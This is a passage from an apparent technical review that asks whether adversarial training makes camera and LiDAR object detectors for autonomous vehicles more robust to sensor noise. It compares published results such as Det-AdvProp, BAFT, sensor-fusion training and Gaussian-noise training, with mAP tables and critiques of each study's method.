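Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, adapted AdvProp, the classifier method that keeps separate normalisation statistics for clean and adversarial images, to detectors. They first tried the simple version, which attacks the total loss. It did about as well as attacking the class loss alone, or slightly worse. They attribute this to the gradients of the two losses, which often point in different directions and partly cancel. Their own method, Det-AdvProp, treats each training image as follows:

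1. Compute one FGSM perturbation that raises the class loss and another that raises the position loss. At the usual setting, neither changes any colour value by more than one step out of 255.
2. Run the detector on both perturbed images and keep the one with the higher total loss.
3. Pass the clean image through the network with one set of normalisation statistics, and the chosen adversarial image with a second set. (These statistics are the averages and spreads that the network uses to rescale its internal values.)
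4. Add the two total losses and adjust the shared weights to reduce the sum.

After training, engineers discard the second set of statistics, so the finished detector is no larger or slower than an ordinary one.

Xiangning Chen's team trained six sizes of the detector EfficientDet on COCO and tested them on clean images and on COCO-C, the corrupted version that Michaelis and colleagues made. These are the mAP scores with attacks that simply raise the loss, without aiming for a particular wrong label:

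| Detector | Clean, ordinary | Clean, Det-AdvProp | Corrupted, ordinary | Corrupted, Det-AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0 (smallest) | 34.3 | 34.0 | 21.4 | 22.1 |
| D1 | 40.2 | 40.1 | 24.4 | 26.1 |
| D2 | 43.5 | 43.4 | 26.7 | 28.0 |
| D3 | 46.8 | 47.6 | 28.8 | 30.8 |
| D4 | 49.3 | 49.8 | 30.1 | 32.8 |
| D5 (largest) | 51.3 | 51.8 | 31.4 | 33.7 |

Scores improved most under random noise, by up to 4.36 points for Gaussian noise and 4.08 for shot noise, and the gains tended to grow with severity. Scores rose on all 15 corruptions, including fog and low contrast, where adversarial training had made classifiers worse. The separate statistics may be the reason, since AdvProp also avoided most of the loss in fog on CIFAR-10. The paper's headline gain of 3.8 points on COCO-C comes from combining Det-AdvProp with AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen image alterations. Det-AdvProp alone added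 at most 2.7 points.

D4's gain on corrupted images is larger than a general improvement in the detector would explain. Michaelis and colleagues compared versions of Faster R-CNN with different backbones, the part of the network that extracts features. Each corruption except blur lowered every version's score by about the same number of points, regardless of its score on clean images. If D4 followed that pattern, its gain of 0.5 points on clean images would bring a gain of about 0.5 on corrupted images, but it gained 2.7. Longer training doesn't explain the difference either. Det-AdvProp takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training, but ordinary training for three times as long left the COCO-C scores unchanged. The adversarial images therefore very probably caused the extra gain. Using AdvProp only to pretrain the backbone did not have this effect, because most of the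 benefit disappeared during fine-tuning.

It is unclear whether lower adversarial sensitivity explains the gain, because the paper reports no scores under attack. The detector may still be easy to attack, since it runs with the clean-image statistics but was trained on adversarial images only with the other set. If so, Det-AdvProp would be evidence only that adversarial images make good training data for noise, not that lower adversarial sensitivity makes detectors more reliable under it.

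Two comparisons within the paper give the stronger claim some support. Training on attacks that aimed for random wrong labels, and so raised the loss less, usually brought smaller gains on corrupted images (31.8 compared with 32.8 for D4). Training on attacks on the class loss alone helped more than training on attacks on the position loss alone (30.5 compared with 30.0 for D3). The researchers infer that corruptions may mainly harm classification. If so, noise would mainly lower the class scores of objects that a vehicle needs to detect, and the choice of threshold would matter even more.

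### Ordinary adversarial training

A more direct test of the claim sits in the same paper's appendix. Xiangning Chen and colleagues also trained two of the detectors with an earlier method by Haichao Zhang and Jianyu Wang, which extends Mądry's form of adversarial training to detection. They used the same radius of one colour step:

| Training | D1, clean | D1, corrupted | D3, clean | D3, corrupted |
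|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2 | 24.4 | 46.8 | 28.8 |
| Adversarial | 38.0 | 24.7 | 45.3 | 29.9 |
| Det-AdvProp | 40.5 | 25.6 | 47.6 | 30.8 |

After adversarial training, D3 kept 66% of its clean mAP on corrupted images, compared with 62% after ordinary training and 65% after Det-AdvProp. But its clean mAP was lower, so most of that advantage disappeared. D1 lost 2.2 points on clean images and gained only 0.3 on corrupted ones. The loss on clean images can be much larger, and Zhang and Wang reported a drop of 12 points.

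Accuracy under noise may have improved more than these averages suggest. With classifiers, large gains under noise and large losses in fog nearly cancelled out at some radii, and the appendix doesn't report results for each corruption separately in this comparison. The results show that ordinary adversarial training lowers a detector's accuracy on clean images even at a very small radius, but not how much it helps under noise.

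### Adversarial contrastive learning

In *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions in Object Detectors*, Kotyan and Vargas (2023) tested a different method on BDD100K, a collection of real driving scenes. Their method uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar internal descriptions to two versions of the same image and different ones to different images. Here, one version is clean and the other is adversarial. The network is trained at the same time to classify both versions correctly.

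They trained one Faster R-CNN this way and compared it with an ordinarily trained one. A selection of their mAP scores, in percent:

| Test images | Ordinary | Adversarial contrastive | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 43.04 | 47.94 | +4.90 |
| Gaussian noise | 25.83 | 33.75 | +7.92 |
| Shot noise | 26.89 | 33.94 | +7.05 |
| Impulse noise | 24.55 | 31.14 | +6.59 |
| Speckle noise | 28.94 | 33.24 | +4.30 |
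| Contrast | 32.08 | 46.10 | +14.02 |
| Fog | 33.25 | 27.16 | −6.09 |
| Snow | 38.13 | 28.04 | −10.09 |
| Average of 19 corruptions | 31.11 | 36.71 | +5.60 |

The new detector was much better on clean images, which is unusual for a method that includes adversarial training. This general improvement could account for most of the average gain on corrupted images. Across the four types of noise, the detector gained an average of 6.5 points, about 1.6 more than on clean images, but it gained less on speckle noise than on clean images.

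Kotyan and Vargas suggest that detection got worse in snow and fog because these differ most from the perturbations used in training. Adversarially trained classifiers also got worse in fog, but they got worse at low contrast too, whereas here low contrast shows the biggest gain. The experiment can't establish what caused these changes, because it included no detector trained with only the contrastive part or only the adversarial part, and no test under attack. It does add a real driving dataset to the evidence for a gain under noise.

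### Comparing 61 detectors

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) compares 61 existing detectors, nearly all trained on COCO. If lower adversarial sensitivity goes with fewer errors in noise, the detectors that do best under attack should also do best on corrupted images. The paper reports each detector's lowest mAP under two iterative attacks, PGD and a variant without the random start, at an l-infinity radius of 8/255. It also reports each detector's lowest mAP on any of 23 corruptions at severity 3.

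The study found no correlation between the detectors' attack scores and corruption scores, but clean mAP correlated strongly with the corruption score. An engineer choosing among published detectors would therefore learn more about this corruption score from clean mAP than from an attack.

This result is only weak evidence against the claim. The corruption score is a minimum across corruptions, and it was very low for every detector because nearly all of them failed completely on a few, such as simulated motion blur and 3D fog. The researchers concede that scores this low support hardly any conclusion about attacks. The low scores can't fully explain the result, though, because they still correlated with clean mAP. A worse problem for this question is that a minimum set by motion blur and fog contains almost no information about noise. A detector could double its mAP in Gaussian noise without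 changing its score. The paper states that the findings also hold for average scores, but it does not plot average corruption scores against attack scores for detectors.

The choice of models matters even more, because the detectors were standard published versions and none was identified as adversarially trained. As with synthetic and real corruptions, a correlation across different models, or the lack of one, can't show how adversarial training would affect any one of them.

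The paper's more favourable result comes from 76 models that assign a class to every pixel. Their performance under l2 attacks correlated positively with their performance on corrupted images. The main text calls this correlation "positive, but not strong", although the summary table lists it as strong. The same caution applies here, because clean performance also correlated strongly with performance under l2 attacks, so better models may simply do better on both tests. Under l-infinity attacks at 8/255, almost all of these models failed, so the correlation could not be assessed.

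In one example image from the paper, a PGD attack made a Deformable DETR detector report objects that weren't there, while zoom blur and simulated fog made it miss most of the real ones. Training that removes the false objects would raise mAP under attack but might not reduce the misses caused by blur and fog.

### When mAP and road errors disagree

Suppose a detector processes a noisy frame with five pedestrians before and after adversarial training. Its candidate boxes, ranked by score, are:

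| Rank | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95, pedestrian | 0.90, pedestrian |
| 2 | 0.90, pedestrian | 0.80, pedestrian |
| 3 | 0.70, signpost | 0.65, signpost |
| 4 | 0.60, pedestrian | 0.55, shadow |
| 5 | 0.30, shadow | 0.45, pedestrian |
| 6 | – | 0.40, pedestrian |
| 7 | – | 0.35, pedestrian |

Average precision, calculated by the eleven-level method, rises from 0.59 to 0.84 because the detector now draws a box around every pedestrian. But on the road, with the threshold at 0.5, it misses three pedestrians instead of two and reports two false ones instead of one.

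Lowering the threshold to 0.33 would recover all five pedestrians with no further false positives in this frame. But the vehicle uses the same threshold in other frames, where a lower value may cause more false positives from shadows and signposts. Adversarial training changed classifiers' confidence on noisy images, so engineers who adopt it for a detector should at least retune the threshold. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) studies a separate threshold for each kind of weather.

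None of the experiments described so far has separate results for misses and false positives under noise. Xiangning Chen and colleagues came closest by estimating how many mAP points are lost to each type of error. For D5, Det-AdvProp combined with AutoAugment reduced the points lost to misses from 9.31 to 8.50 and the points lost to false positives from 17.01 to 16.68. Both figures fell for all six detectors, though errors from mistaking background for an object rose in four of them. These estimates cover only clean images, and they describe the whole ranking of detections rather than one confidence threshold.

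### Stop signs and following distances

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) report precision and recall under noise in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*. They retrained the detector YOLOv8 on 416 attacked images of stop signs and tested it on images with other perturbations, including Gaussian noise. Their attacks included Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size; RP2, which computes a pattern that an attacker could print and stick on the sign; and SimBA, which needs no gradients and tries small random changes one after another.

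Precision and recall together give the number of errors per 100 real signs. In Gaussian noise, these were approximately:

| Training | Missed signs | False reports | mAP at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 36.9 | 2.7 | 70.5 |
| Adversarial, FGSM images | 1.4 | 0.7 | 94.5 |
| Adversarial, Auto-PGD images | 1.4 | 0.3 | 98.9 |
| Adversarial, RP2 images | 45.5 | 4.6 | 55.1 |
| Adversarial, mixed images | 3.3 | 1.4 | 90.6 |
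| Contrastive, SimBA images | 46.2 | 17.6 | 79.6 |

Training on FGSM or Auto-PGD images nearly eliminated the misses and also reduced false reports. This is the strongest result in favour of the claim for camera detectors. Training on Gaussian noise also helped against adversarial attacks, raising recall under FGSM from 61.0% to 93.7%.

Training against the RP2 attack made both errors more common. Cheng Chen and colleagues think the detector had overfitted to the RP2 pattern. That pattern covers only the sign, while noise covers the whole image, so learning to resist the pattern does not necessarily help a detector resist noise. The choice of attack used in training therefore matters to engineers who want to reduce errors caused by noise.

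The last row shows that the invented example is plausible. Contrastive learning with SimBA images raised mAP by nine points compared with no defence, but the detector missed more signs and made over six times as many false reports. The paper doesn't state the confidence threshold, and a different one might well have reversed the result.

Several limitations make the large gains uncertain. The detector had only one class to find, the paper doesn't state how strong the noise was, and the retrained models seem to have been trained and tested on differently perturbed versions of the same photographs. No comparison model had extra training on clean versions, which might have improved recall by itself. The undefended detector's recall was 89.3% under the Auto-PGD attack but only 63.1% under random noise. A well-run attack should do at least as much harm as random noise of the same size, so either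 the noise was much larger or the attack was weak. If the attack was weak, withstanding it is poor evidence of low adversarial sensitivity.

The same team tested OpenPilot, Comma.ai's driver-assistance system, whose network estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. They perturbed the part of the image that showed that vehicle. Noise had little effect even before adversarial training, changing the average estimate by at most 0.3 metres. The Auto-PGD attack changed it by 34.45 metres when the vehicle was less than 20 metres away, and training on a mixture of attacks and noise reduced this change to 5.84 metres.

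In noise, however, the network with mixed training had an average error of −43.04 metres for vehicles 60 to 80 metres away. With that error, a car 70 metres ahead would seem to be 27 metres away, close enough to cause needless braking at motorway speed. Cheng Chen and colleagues suggest that the training favoured short distances at the expense of long ones. But that doesn't explain why the same network's average error at that range was below 1.5 metres under each of the three separate attacks. The −43.04 metre figure may come from a few extreme frames or a mistake in the table. If it is correct, adversarial training increased the error in noise from a negligible level to a dangerous one.

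## Does adversarial training help LiDAR and sensor fusion?

Adversarial training has raised LiDAR detectors' mAP under several simulated sensor faults. However, the experiments compared it only with normal training, so random changes to the training scans might have worked just as well. For systems that combine a camera with LiDAR, most of the evidence concerns attacks rather than noise. That evidence is discouraging because training against attacks on one sensor can make the detector easier to attack through the other.

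### Moving, removing and adding points

A LiDAR scan is a list of points in space, called a point cloud, so an attacker can move points, remove them or add new ones. Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022) adapted all three attacks to object detectors in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*. Each attack starts from the gradient of the detector's loss with respect to the points' coordinates.

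- To move points, the attack repeats the steps of PGD and pulls back any point that has strayed more than ε from its original position. Here ε is a distance, such as 5 cm, and every point in the scan may move that far.
- To remove points, the attack deletes those with the longest gradients, because small shifts in them change the loss most. It then recomputes the gradients and deletes more, over 10 rounds.
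- To add points, the attack copies those with the longest gradients and moves the copies to raise the loss.

Zhang and colleagues argue that natural faults cause similar changes: jitter moves points, missing beams remove them, crosstalk adds false ones, and snow can do all three.

Natural faults aren't concentrated on the points that matter most, though. Suppose a scan has 100,000 points, seven of them on a distant pedestrian. If a fault deletes 2% of the points at random, there is an 87% chance that all seven remain. The attack can delete any 2,000 points, so it can erase the pedestrian and several cars as well.

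For jitter, the gap between the attack and the fault is smaller. If range errors have a standard deviation of 2 cm, about 99% of points stay within 5 cm of their true positions. A 5 cm radius therefore comes much closer to containing the whole disturbance than the usual radii do for a camera frame, although roughly 1,200 points in the scan still move farther.

### Eight detectors on KITTI

Zhang and colleagues attacked eight detectors on KITTI and Waymo. On KITTI, moving points by up to 10 cm left the detectors with an average of 47% of their clean mAP. Removing 2% of the points left 62%, and adding 164 points left 82%. PointPillar had the worst result, as moving points cut its mAP from 67.2 to 4.9.

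The attack that moves points worked poorly on voxel-based detectors, which divide space into small boxes (voxels) and usually represent each box by the average of its points. With averaging, all the points in a voxel have the same gradient, so the attack pushes them all the same way. Some cross into a neighbouring voxel, which changes the detector's input in a way the gradient does not capture. For SECOND, a detector with 5 cm voxels, a 7 cm attack raised mAP to 103% of its clean value. Reversing the direction of every shift lowered mAP to 86% of its clean value, and the researchers used the reversed attack from then on.

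### Balanced adversarial focal training

Ordinary adversarial training often lowered the detectors' clean mAP. To limit this loss, Zhang and colleagues developed balanced adversarial focal training (BAFT), which trains on each clean scan together with an attacked copy and gives more weight to whichever has the higher loss. With L_c as the loss on the clean scan and L_a as the loss on the attacked copy, the weight of the clean scan is

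$$w_c \propto -(1-p_c)^2 \log p_c + 0.5, \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{-L_c}}{e^{-L_c}+e^{-L_a}}$$

The attacked copy's weight has the same form, and the two weights are scaled to add up to 1. If the losses are 1 and 2, the clean scan gets about 30% of the weight and the attacked copy about 70%.

The training attacks moved points by up to 5 cm, removed 2% of them, or added 164 points within a 5 cm limit. To save time, the researchers used a single step in training, compared with 40 steps for moving points in the tests. Averaging their KITTI results over the eight detectors gives these mAP scores, with each detector tested against the kind of attack it had trained on:

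| Attack | Clean: normal | Clean: adversarial | Clean: BAFT | Attacked: normal | Attacked: adversarial | Attacked: BAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving points | 72.1 | 70.2 | 72.4 | 34.5 | 63.3 | 61.7 |
| Removing points | 72.1 | 72.7 | 74.3 | 45.0 | 51.2 | 51.3 |
| Adding points | 72.1 | 62.9 | 69.1 | 61.4 | 60.3 | 65.0 |

Ordinary adversarial training on moved points lowered clean mAP for seven of the eight detectors, by up to 4.3 points. Training on added points was far more harmful to the two detectors that work directly on points instead of voxels. PointRCNN's clean mAP fell from 72.62 to 36.93, and 3DSSD's from 71.48 to 36.00. Both also did worse under attack than without the training. BAFT recovered much of the lost clean mAP, but PointRCNN's was still 9.5 points below normal.

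Training on scans with points removed gave the best results. With BAFT, it raised clean mAP for all eight detectors, by an average of 2.2 points. Much of BAFT's advantage seems to come from keeping clean scans in the training. In a test of the detector PDV using scans with points moved, adding the two losses without weighting them raised clean mAP from 71.7 to 73.6, and BAFT's weights raised it to 74.3.

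### Five simulated faults

Zhang and colleagues then tested the BAFT detectors on KITTI scans with five simulated faults. They simulated missing beams by deleting the points from 32 of the sensor's 64 beams, and local dropout by deleting half the points on every object. They simulated snow with a physical model, jitter by adding Gaussian noise of 6 cm to each coordinate, and crosstalk by copying 0.8% of the points and scattering the copies by several metres.

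These faults are much larger than the changes used in training. Under the simulated jitter, only about one point in eight stays within 5 cm of its original position, and missing beams remove roughly half of the scan, compared with 2% in training. Any gain therefore can't come only from the faults falling within the range of changes used in training.

The researchers report that BAFT consistently beat normal training on these faults. Their example is SECOND, trained on removed points. Its clean mAP also rose, from 69.64 to 70.34, which accounts for part of the gain:

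| Fault | Gain in mAP | Gain beyond that on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Missing beams | 3.12 | 2.42 |
| Local dropout | 3.58 | 2.88 |
| Snow | 0.88 | 0.18 |

The gains for missing beams and local dropout are large enough to suggest a real improvement in handling lost points. In snow, SECOND's gain was barely larger than its gain on clean scans.

It is unclear whether the attack caused these gains, because the only comparison is with normal training. BAFT also showed the detector incomplete scans, which normal training may not have done to the same extent. To isolate the attack's effect, the researchers would have needed to train another SECOND model the same way but with 2% of the points deleted at random. For attacks that move points, the equivalent comparison is random jitter of the same size. An engineer would also want a comparison with training on the faults themselves, such as scans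 with whole beams missing, because if that worked equally well, there would be no need to compute attacks.

### Higher scores under attack

Some adversarially trained detectors scored much higher on attacked scans than on clean ones. After training on scans with moved points, SECOND scored 84.99 mAP on attacked scans and 65.62 on clean ones. PDV scored 87.61 and 71.65. An attack can always leave the scan unchanged, so a well-run attack should not improve a detector's results.

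One possible explanation is label leaking. The attack uses the true boxes to compute its shifts, so the moved points contain information about where the objects are. Because training used a simple one-step attack, the detector may have learned to infer the boxes from the pattern of shifts. Such a detector would look very resistant in this test, but this learned skill would not help it with ordinary jitter, which contains no information about the boxes.

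The attack may also have pushed points in the wrong direction. Every detector that scored higher under attack was voxel-based, and Zhang and colleagues already had to reverse the shifts for that type. Training on the reversed shifts could have changed which direction does harm. Running the attack in both directions and keeping the lower score would have tested this.

Two other results suggest that the attacks were weak. Shifts computed for SECOND itself reduced it to 71% of its clean mAP, while shifts computed for a different network, which labels individual points, reduced it to 48%. An attack designed for the detector should do more damage than one designed for another network. When the researchers let added points move up to 1 metre instead of 50 cm, SECOND's mAP under attack rose from 53.6 to 60.4. The larger limit includes every position allowed by the smaller one, so the search must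 have missed more harmful positions.

High scores under the point-moving attack are therefore poor evidence that a voxel-based detector has low adversarial sensitivity. This problem affects the missing-beam result less, because SECOND had trained on removed points. Its mAP under the point-removal attack rose only from 47.3 to 51.3 and stayed well below its clean score, as expected if the attack works.

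### Comparisons with random augmentation

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions*, provide something closer to the missing comparison, though for classifiers that name a single object. They built ModelNet40-C, which applies 15 corruptions to point clouds made from computer models of objects. They compared adversarial training on moved points with PointCutMix-R, a method that merges randomly chosen points from two objects into one training example. These are error rates in percent, averaged over five types of noise:

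| Network | Normal training | Adversarial training | PointCutMix-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 32.7 | 28.4 | 18.0 |
| DGCNN | 25.7 | 13.8 | 11.4 |
| PCT | 28.1 | 14.7 | 10.5 |

Adversarial training nearly halved the errors of two of the three networks, but the random method worked better for all three. The random method also left error rates on clean data almost unchanged, while adversarial training raised them by 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points. When points were missing or unevenly spread, adversarial training helped PCT but made little difference to PointNet and DGCNN. This fits the idea that a network can resist small shifts without handling missing points well.

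The comparison is imperfect because the two methods don't change the training data by equal amounts. The noise average also includes stray background points, a corruption that PointCutMix-R closely resembles, so its lead might be smaller for jitter alone. *Target-Guided Adversarial Point Cloud Transformer Towards Recognition Against Real-world Corruptions* (2024) reports more favourable results for an adversarial method on ModelNet-C, a similar benchmark with seven corruptions. That method makes a classifier learn patterns other than the ones it relies on most, rather than training it on moved points.

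In the closest comparison for detectors, the adversarial method did better. Li and colleagues trained their KITTI detectors with part-aware augmentation, which changes parts of objects at random, for example by dropping points or adding noise. The detectors still lost 10.85 points of average precision to corruption, compared with 11.01 without the augmentation. When the corruption removed LiDAR points from objects, the augmentation recovered less than 0.4 points, compared with 3.58 for SECOND with BAFT. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different detectors, scores and strengths of corruption, but it suggests that random augmentation doesn't automatically match BAFT.

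Zhang and colleagues tested the reverse effect, whether part-aware augmentation also protects against attacks. When attacks moved points by up to 10 cm, detectors kept 47.9% of their clean mAP with the augmentation, compared with 47.3% without it. They suggest that attacked scans may be too different from naturally corrupted ones. However, the same augmentation barely reduced errors under natural corruption in Li's tests, so it may have provided little robustness that could transfer to attacks.

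*3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (2023) presents a method that learns a grid of shifts that lower a detector's confidence in a car, then applies them to cars in the training scans. As in range jitter, points move only along the laser beam, but neighbouring points move together to keep the surface smooth, whereas jitter moves each point separately. The method is meant to prepare detectors for unusual shapes, such as damaged or vintage cars, so better detection of those cars would be weak evidence that it helps with sensor noise.

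### Newer detectors

If adversarial sensitivity were a stable property of a detector, engineers could use it to help predict errors in noise. A benchmark from July 2026 gives reason to doubt that it is. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, ran five attacks designed for LiDAR on two older and two newer detectors. The table gives the share of average precision for cars that each detector lost on nuScenes when the attack moved or added points:

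| Detector | Type | Points moved | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (older) | Voxels | 65.5% | 3.9% |
| FocalFormer3D (newer) | Voxels | 38.9% | 7.8% |
| PillarNeSt (newer) | Pillars | 20.2% | 32.2% |
| PointPillars (older) | Pillars | 10.0% | 85.4% |

Pillar-based detectors divide space into vertical columns instead of small boxes. Of the four detectors tested here, PointPillars was the most resistant to moved points, but it was the most sensitive of the eight in Zhang and colleagues' tests. They traced its weakness to its encoding of each point's distance from the middle of its column and from the other points in that column. Without those distances, it kept 64% of its clean mAP instead of 7%. The two studies used different datasets and attacks, so a detector's rank evidently depends on how researchers attack it.

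Resistance to attack doesn't match resistance to noise either. Three detectors appear in both Zhang's and Li's studies:

| Detector | Clean mAP kept when points moved 10 cm | Precision for cars lost in Gaussian range noise |
|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 70.8% | 12.1 points |
| PV-RCNN | 49.8% | 13.0 points |
| PointRCNN | 14.4% | 10.0 points |

PointRCNN was by far the easiest of the three detectors to attack, but its performance dropped the least under noise. Three detectors are too few to establish a pattern, and none was adversarially trained.

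In the 2026 benchmark, most of the errors caused by attacks were missed objects. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were often more affected than cars, and nearby objects were about as vulnerable as distant ones to attacks that moved points. Noise also causes misses. In Li's tests, Gaussian range noise lowered recall for cars by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Adversarial training that prevents misses under attack might therefore also prevent some under noise. Chandorkar and colleagues recommend adversarial augmentation for future detectors, but their main experiments include neither that training nor natural faults.

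### Combining camera and LiDAR

Many vehicles combine several sensors so that one can make up for another's errors. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied how adversarial training affects such systems. They built two versions of the detector YOLOv4 that take both a camera image and a depth map made from LiDAR points. The early-fusion version combines the two at the input, and the late-fusion version processes them separately before combining the results.

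On clean Waymo data, early fusion had an mAP of 0.361 and late fusion 0.350, compared with 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for LiDAR alone. Both versions were also harder to attack through one sensor than a detector that had only that sensor. Adversarial training then removed some or all of the gain in clean accuracy:

| Training | Early fusion, clean mAP | Late fusion, clean mAP |
|---|---|---|
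| Normal | 0.361 | 0.350 |
| Attacks on all LiDAR points | 0.301 | 0.295 |
| Attacks on LiDAR points on cars only | 0.338 | 0.331 |
| Attacks on the full image | 0.200 | – |

The image attacks changed colour values by no more than 2 steps out of 255, yet training on them cut early fusion's mAP on clean data by almost half. The training also made early fusion easier to attack through the camera, except under very strong attacks that defeated every model.

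Wang and colleagues describe the retrained detectors as too conservative. In one example, late fusion drew a very large box around a car, even in a clean image. Such a box contains the whole car but doesn't show where it ends. If the box has twice the car's area, its IoU is 0.5, so it counts as an error under any stricter requirement. A planner relying on the box might also brake for a car in the next lane. The team's attacks targeted the position loss, which may be why the training affected the boxes so much.

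Training against attacks on one sensor also tended to make the detector easier to attack through the other. The effect was strongest when the training attacks covered the full image and the test attacks moved LiDAR points. This is probably because the network learns to rely less on the image and more on LiDAR, so errors in the LiDAR data do more damage. If so, natural faults such as missing LiDAR beams could also become more harmful, but the experiments didn't include any.

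Restricting the training attacks to the areas around cars reduced these side effects. Training on attacks against both sensors at once also helped, but resistance improved only slightly, and not in every case. All the jointly trained models did worse than the original early-fusion detector when an attack moved only the LiDAR points on cars. The test set had only 202 frames, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

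Earlier work by Kim and Ghosh (2019) tested Gaussian noise on a different camera-LiDAR detector, AVOD. Wang and colleagues report that Kim and Ghosh found training on disturbances to one sensor could be ineffective, while training on disturbances to both made the detector more robust when only one was disturbed. An engineer who wants a fusion system to cope with a noisy camera may therefore need to train it on LiDAR noise as well.

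## Do other methods reduce errors in noise more?

Training a classifier on noisy images has removed far more errors in noise than adversarial training has, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean data. Large pretrained backbones have also greatly improved detectors in noise. But the studies of those detectors didn't test adversarially trained ones, so they can't show which method would work better with equal resources.

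### Training on the worst noise distribution

Gaussian noise training had already beaten adversarial training in noise on CIFAR-10. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, tried it on full-size ImageNet photographs and then added a restricted kind of attacker. Instead of computing one perturbation for each image, the attack in their adversarial noise training chooses a distribution p_φ, and the training draws random noise from it:

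$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big], \qquad \|\delta\|_2=\epsilon$$

The noise generator, a small neural network with parameters φ, turns random numbers into noise. It doesn't receive the image and it processes each pixel separately, so it can't choose noise that pushes the image toward the nearest error. It can only change the noise's distribution, for example by replacing many small pixel changes with a few large ones.

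The researchers started from a pretrained ResNet-50 and alternated between training the generator to raise the loss and training the classifier to lower it. They left half of each batch clean, added noise from the current generator to 30% of the images, and added noise from earlier versions of the generator to the other 20% to keep the classifier robust to them. The noise had an l2 length of 135, which is about the length of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 after clipping to the valid range and far larger than the usual radii in adversarial training.

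They compared their networks with a public ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained adversarially. The table gives accuracy in percent. The attack could change each colour value by 0.001, about a quarter of one colour step:

| Training | Clean data | Three noise types | Other corruptions | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 26.7 | 42.3 | 18.1 |
| Adversarial | 60.5 | 17.3 | 32.0 | 58.5 |
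| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9 | 58.0 | 47.1 | 28.1 |
| Gaussian noise, five strengths | 76.1 | 65.3 | 45.2 | |
| Adversarial noise | 76.0 | 65.0 | 47.7 | 28.6 |

(The clean score for adversarial training comes from the attack test, in which the ordinary network scored 75.2%.)

The adversarially trained network was by far the hardest to attack, but it made the most errors in noise, probably in large part because its accuracy on clean data was low. A larger adversarially trained network, ResNet-152, came closer to its ordinary counterpart in noise (31.5% compared with 33.2%). Nobody had tuned the training radius of these public networks for noise, but when Kireev and colleagues tuned it on ImageNet-100, they gained less than one point on average.

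Training with Gaussian noise at five strengths did as well on the benchmark's noise as learning the worst noise distribution. However, the benchmark's Gaussian noise used the same five strengths, which favours that method. In another test, the researchers increased the Gaussian noise on each image until the network made an error. The median length of the noise at the first error was 39.0 for the ordinary network, 74.8 after training at σ = 0.5, and 136.7 after adversarial noise training. They don't give a figure for the network trained at five strengths.

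These results also suggest that compression is less of a problem than it seemed in Ford and colleagues' experiment, where noise training helped little on JPEG images. Rusak and colleagues tested on the same compressed benchmark and still more than doubled accuracy in noise. They used a different architecture, started from a pretrained network and left half the images clean, and any of these could explain the difference.

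A second version of the generator produces noise correlated across patches of 3 by 3 pixels, which is closer to what a camera produces after demosaicing. The classifier trained with it was 64.3% accurate in the benchmark's noise, about the same as the one trained with independent noise. The benchmark has no correlated noise, so it can't show whether this version would work better on a real camera.

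### Choosing the worst severity

Engineers can also look for the worst case among realistic corruptions, which doesn't require gradients. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) does this for a network that computes a steering angle from one camera image. It uses nine simple corruptions: blur, Gaussian noise, lens distortion, and shifts in red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness.

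To compare the strength of such different corruptions, they used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features of a pretrained network. They defined sensitivity as

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\partial\,\text{MA}}{\partial\,\text{FID}}$$

where MA, the mean accuracy, is the share of steering angles within a tolerance, averaged over six tolerances from 1.5 to 75 degrees. They placed severity levels closer together where sensitivity was high. In each round of training, they found the level of each corruption on which the current network did worst, then trained on those nine sets of images together with the clean ones. A final stage trained on clean images alone and stopped if overall accuracy began to fall.

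On one driving dataset, mean accuracy changed by these numbers of percentage points compared with ordinary training:

| Training | Clean data | One corruption | Several combined | Unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All severity levels | −0.4 | +20.0 | +12.0 | +7.9 |
| Adversarial, on internal features | −0.7 | +10.6 | +7.0 | +8.2 |
| AugMix | −5.2 | +15.0 | +15.5 | +8.9 |
| Worst levels | +0.9 | +20.7 | +17.7 | +9.1 |
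| Worst levels, with frequency branch | +2.1 | +23.9 | +22.1 | +13.8 |

Choosing the worst levels for training was barely better than training on all of them when the test images had one corruption, but it helped more when corruptions were combined. Much of the remaining gain came from the frequency branch, an added part of the network that processes the image's spatial frequencies. The adversarial method in the comparison perturbs statistics of the network's internal features instead of pixels, so its result is weak evidence about ordinary adversarial training.

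After 2,500 seconds of training, the method was more accurate overall than the other methods were after 25,000. Across several driving datasets, its effect on clean data ranged from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 20.3. In a short test with the detector YOLOv4, it raised mAP by about 3 to 5 points in most conditions.

It is unclear how much of this applies to sensor noise. Shen and colleagues found that steering was least sensitive to blur and noise and most sensitive to brightness. Their main results average noise with the other corruptions, so a large average gain could come mostly from better handling of dark and bright images.

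### Learned models of snow and rain

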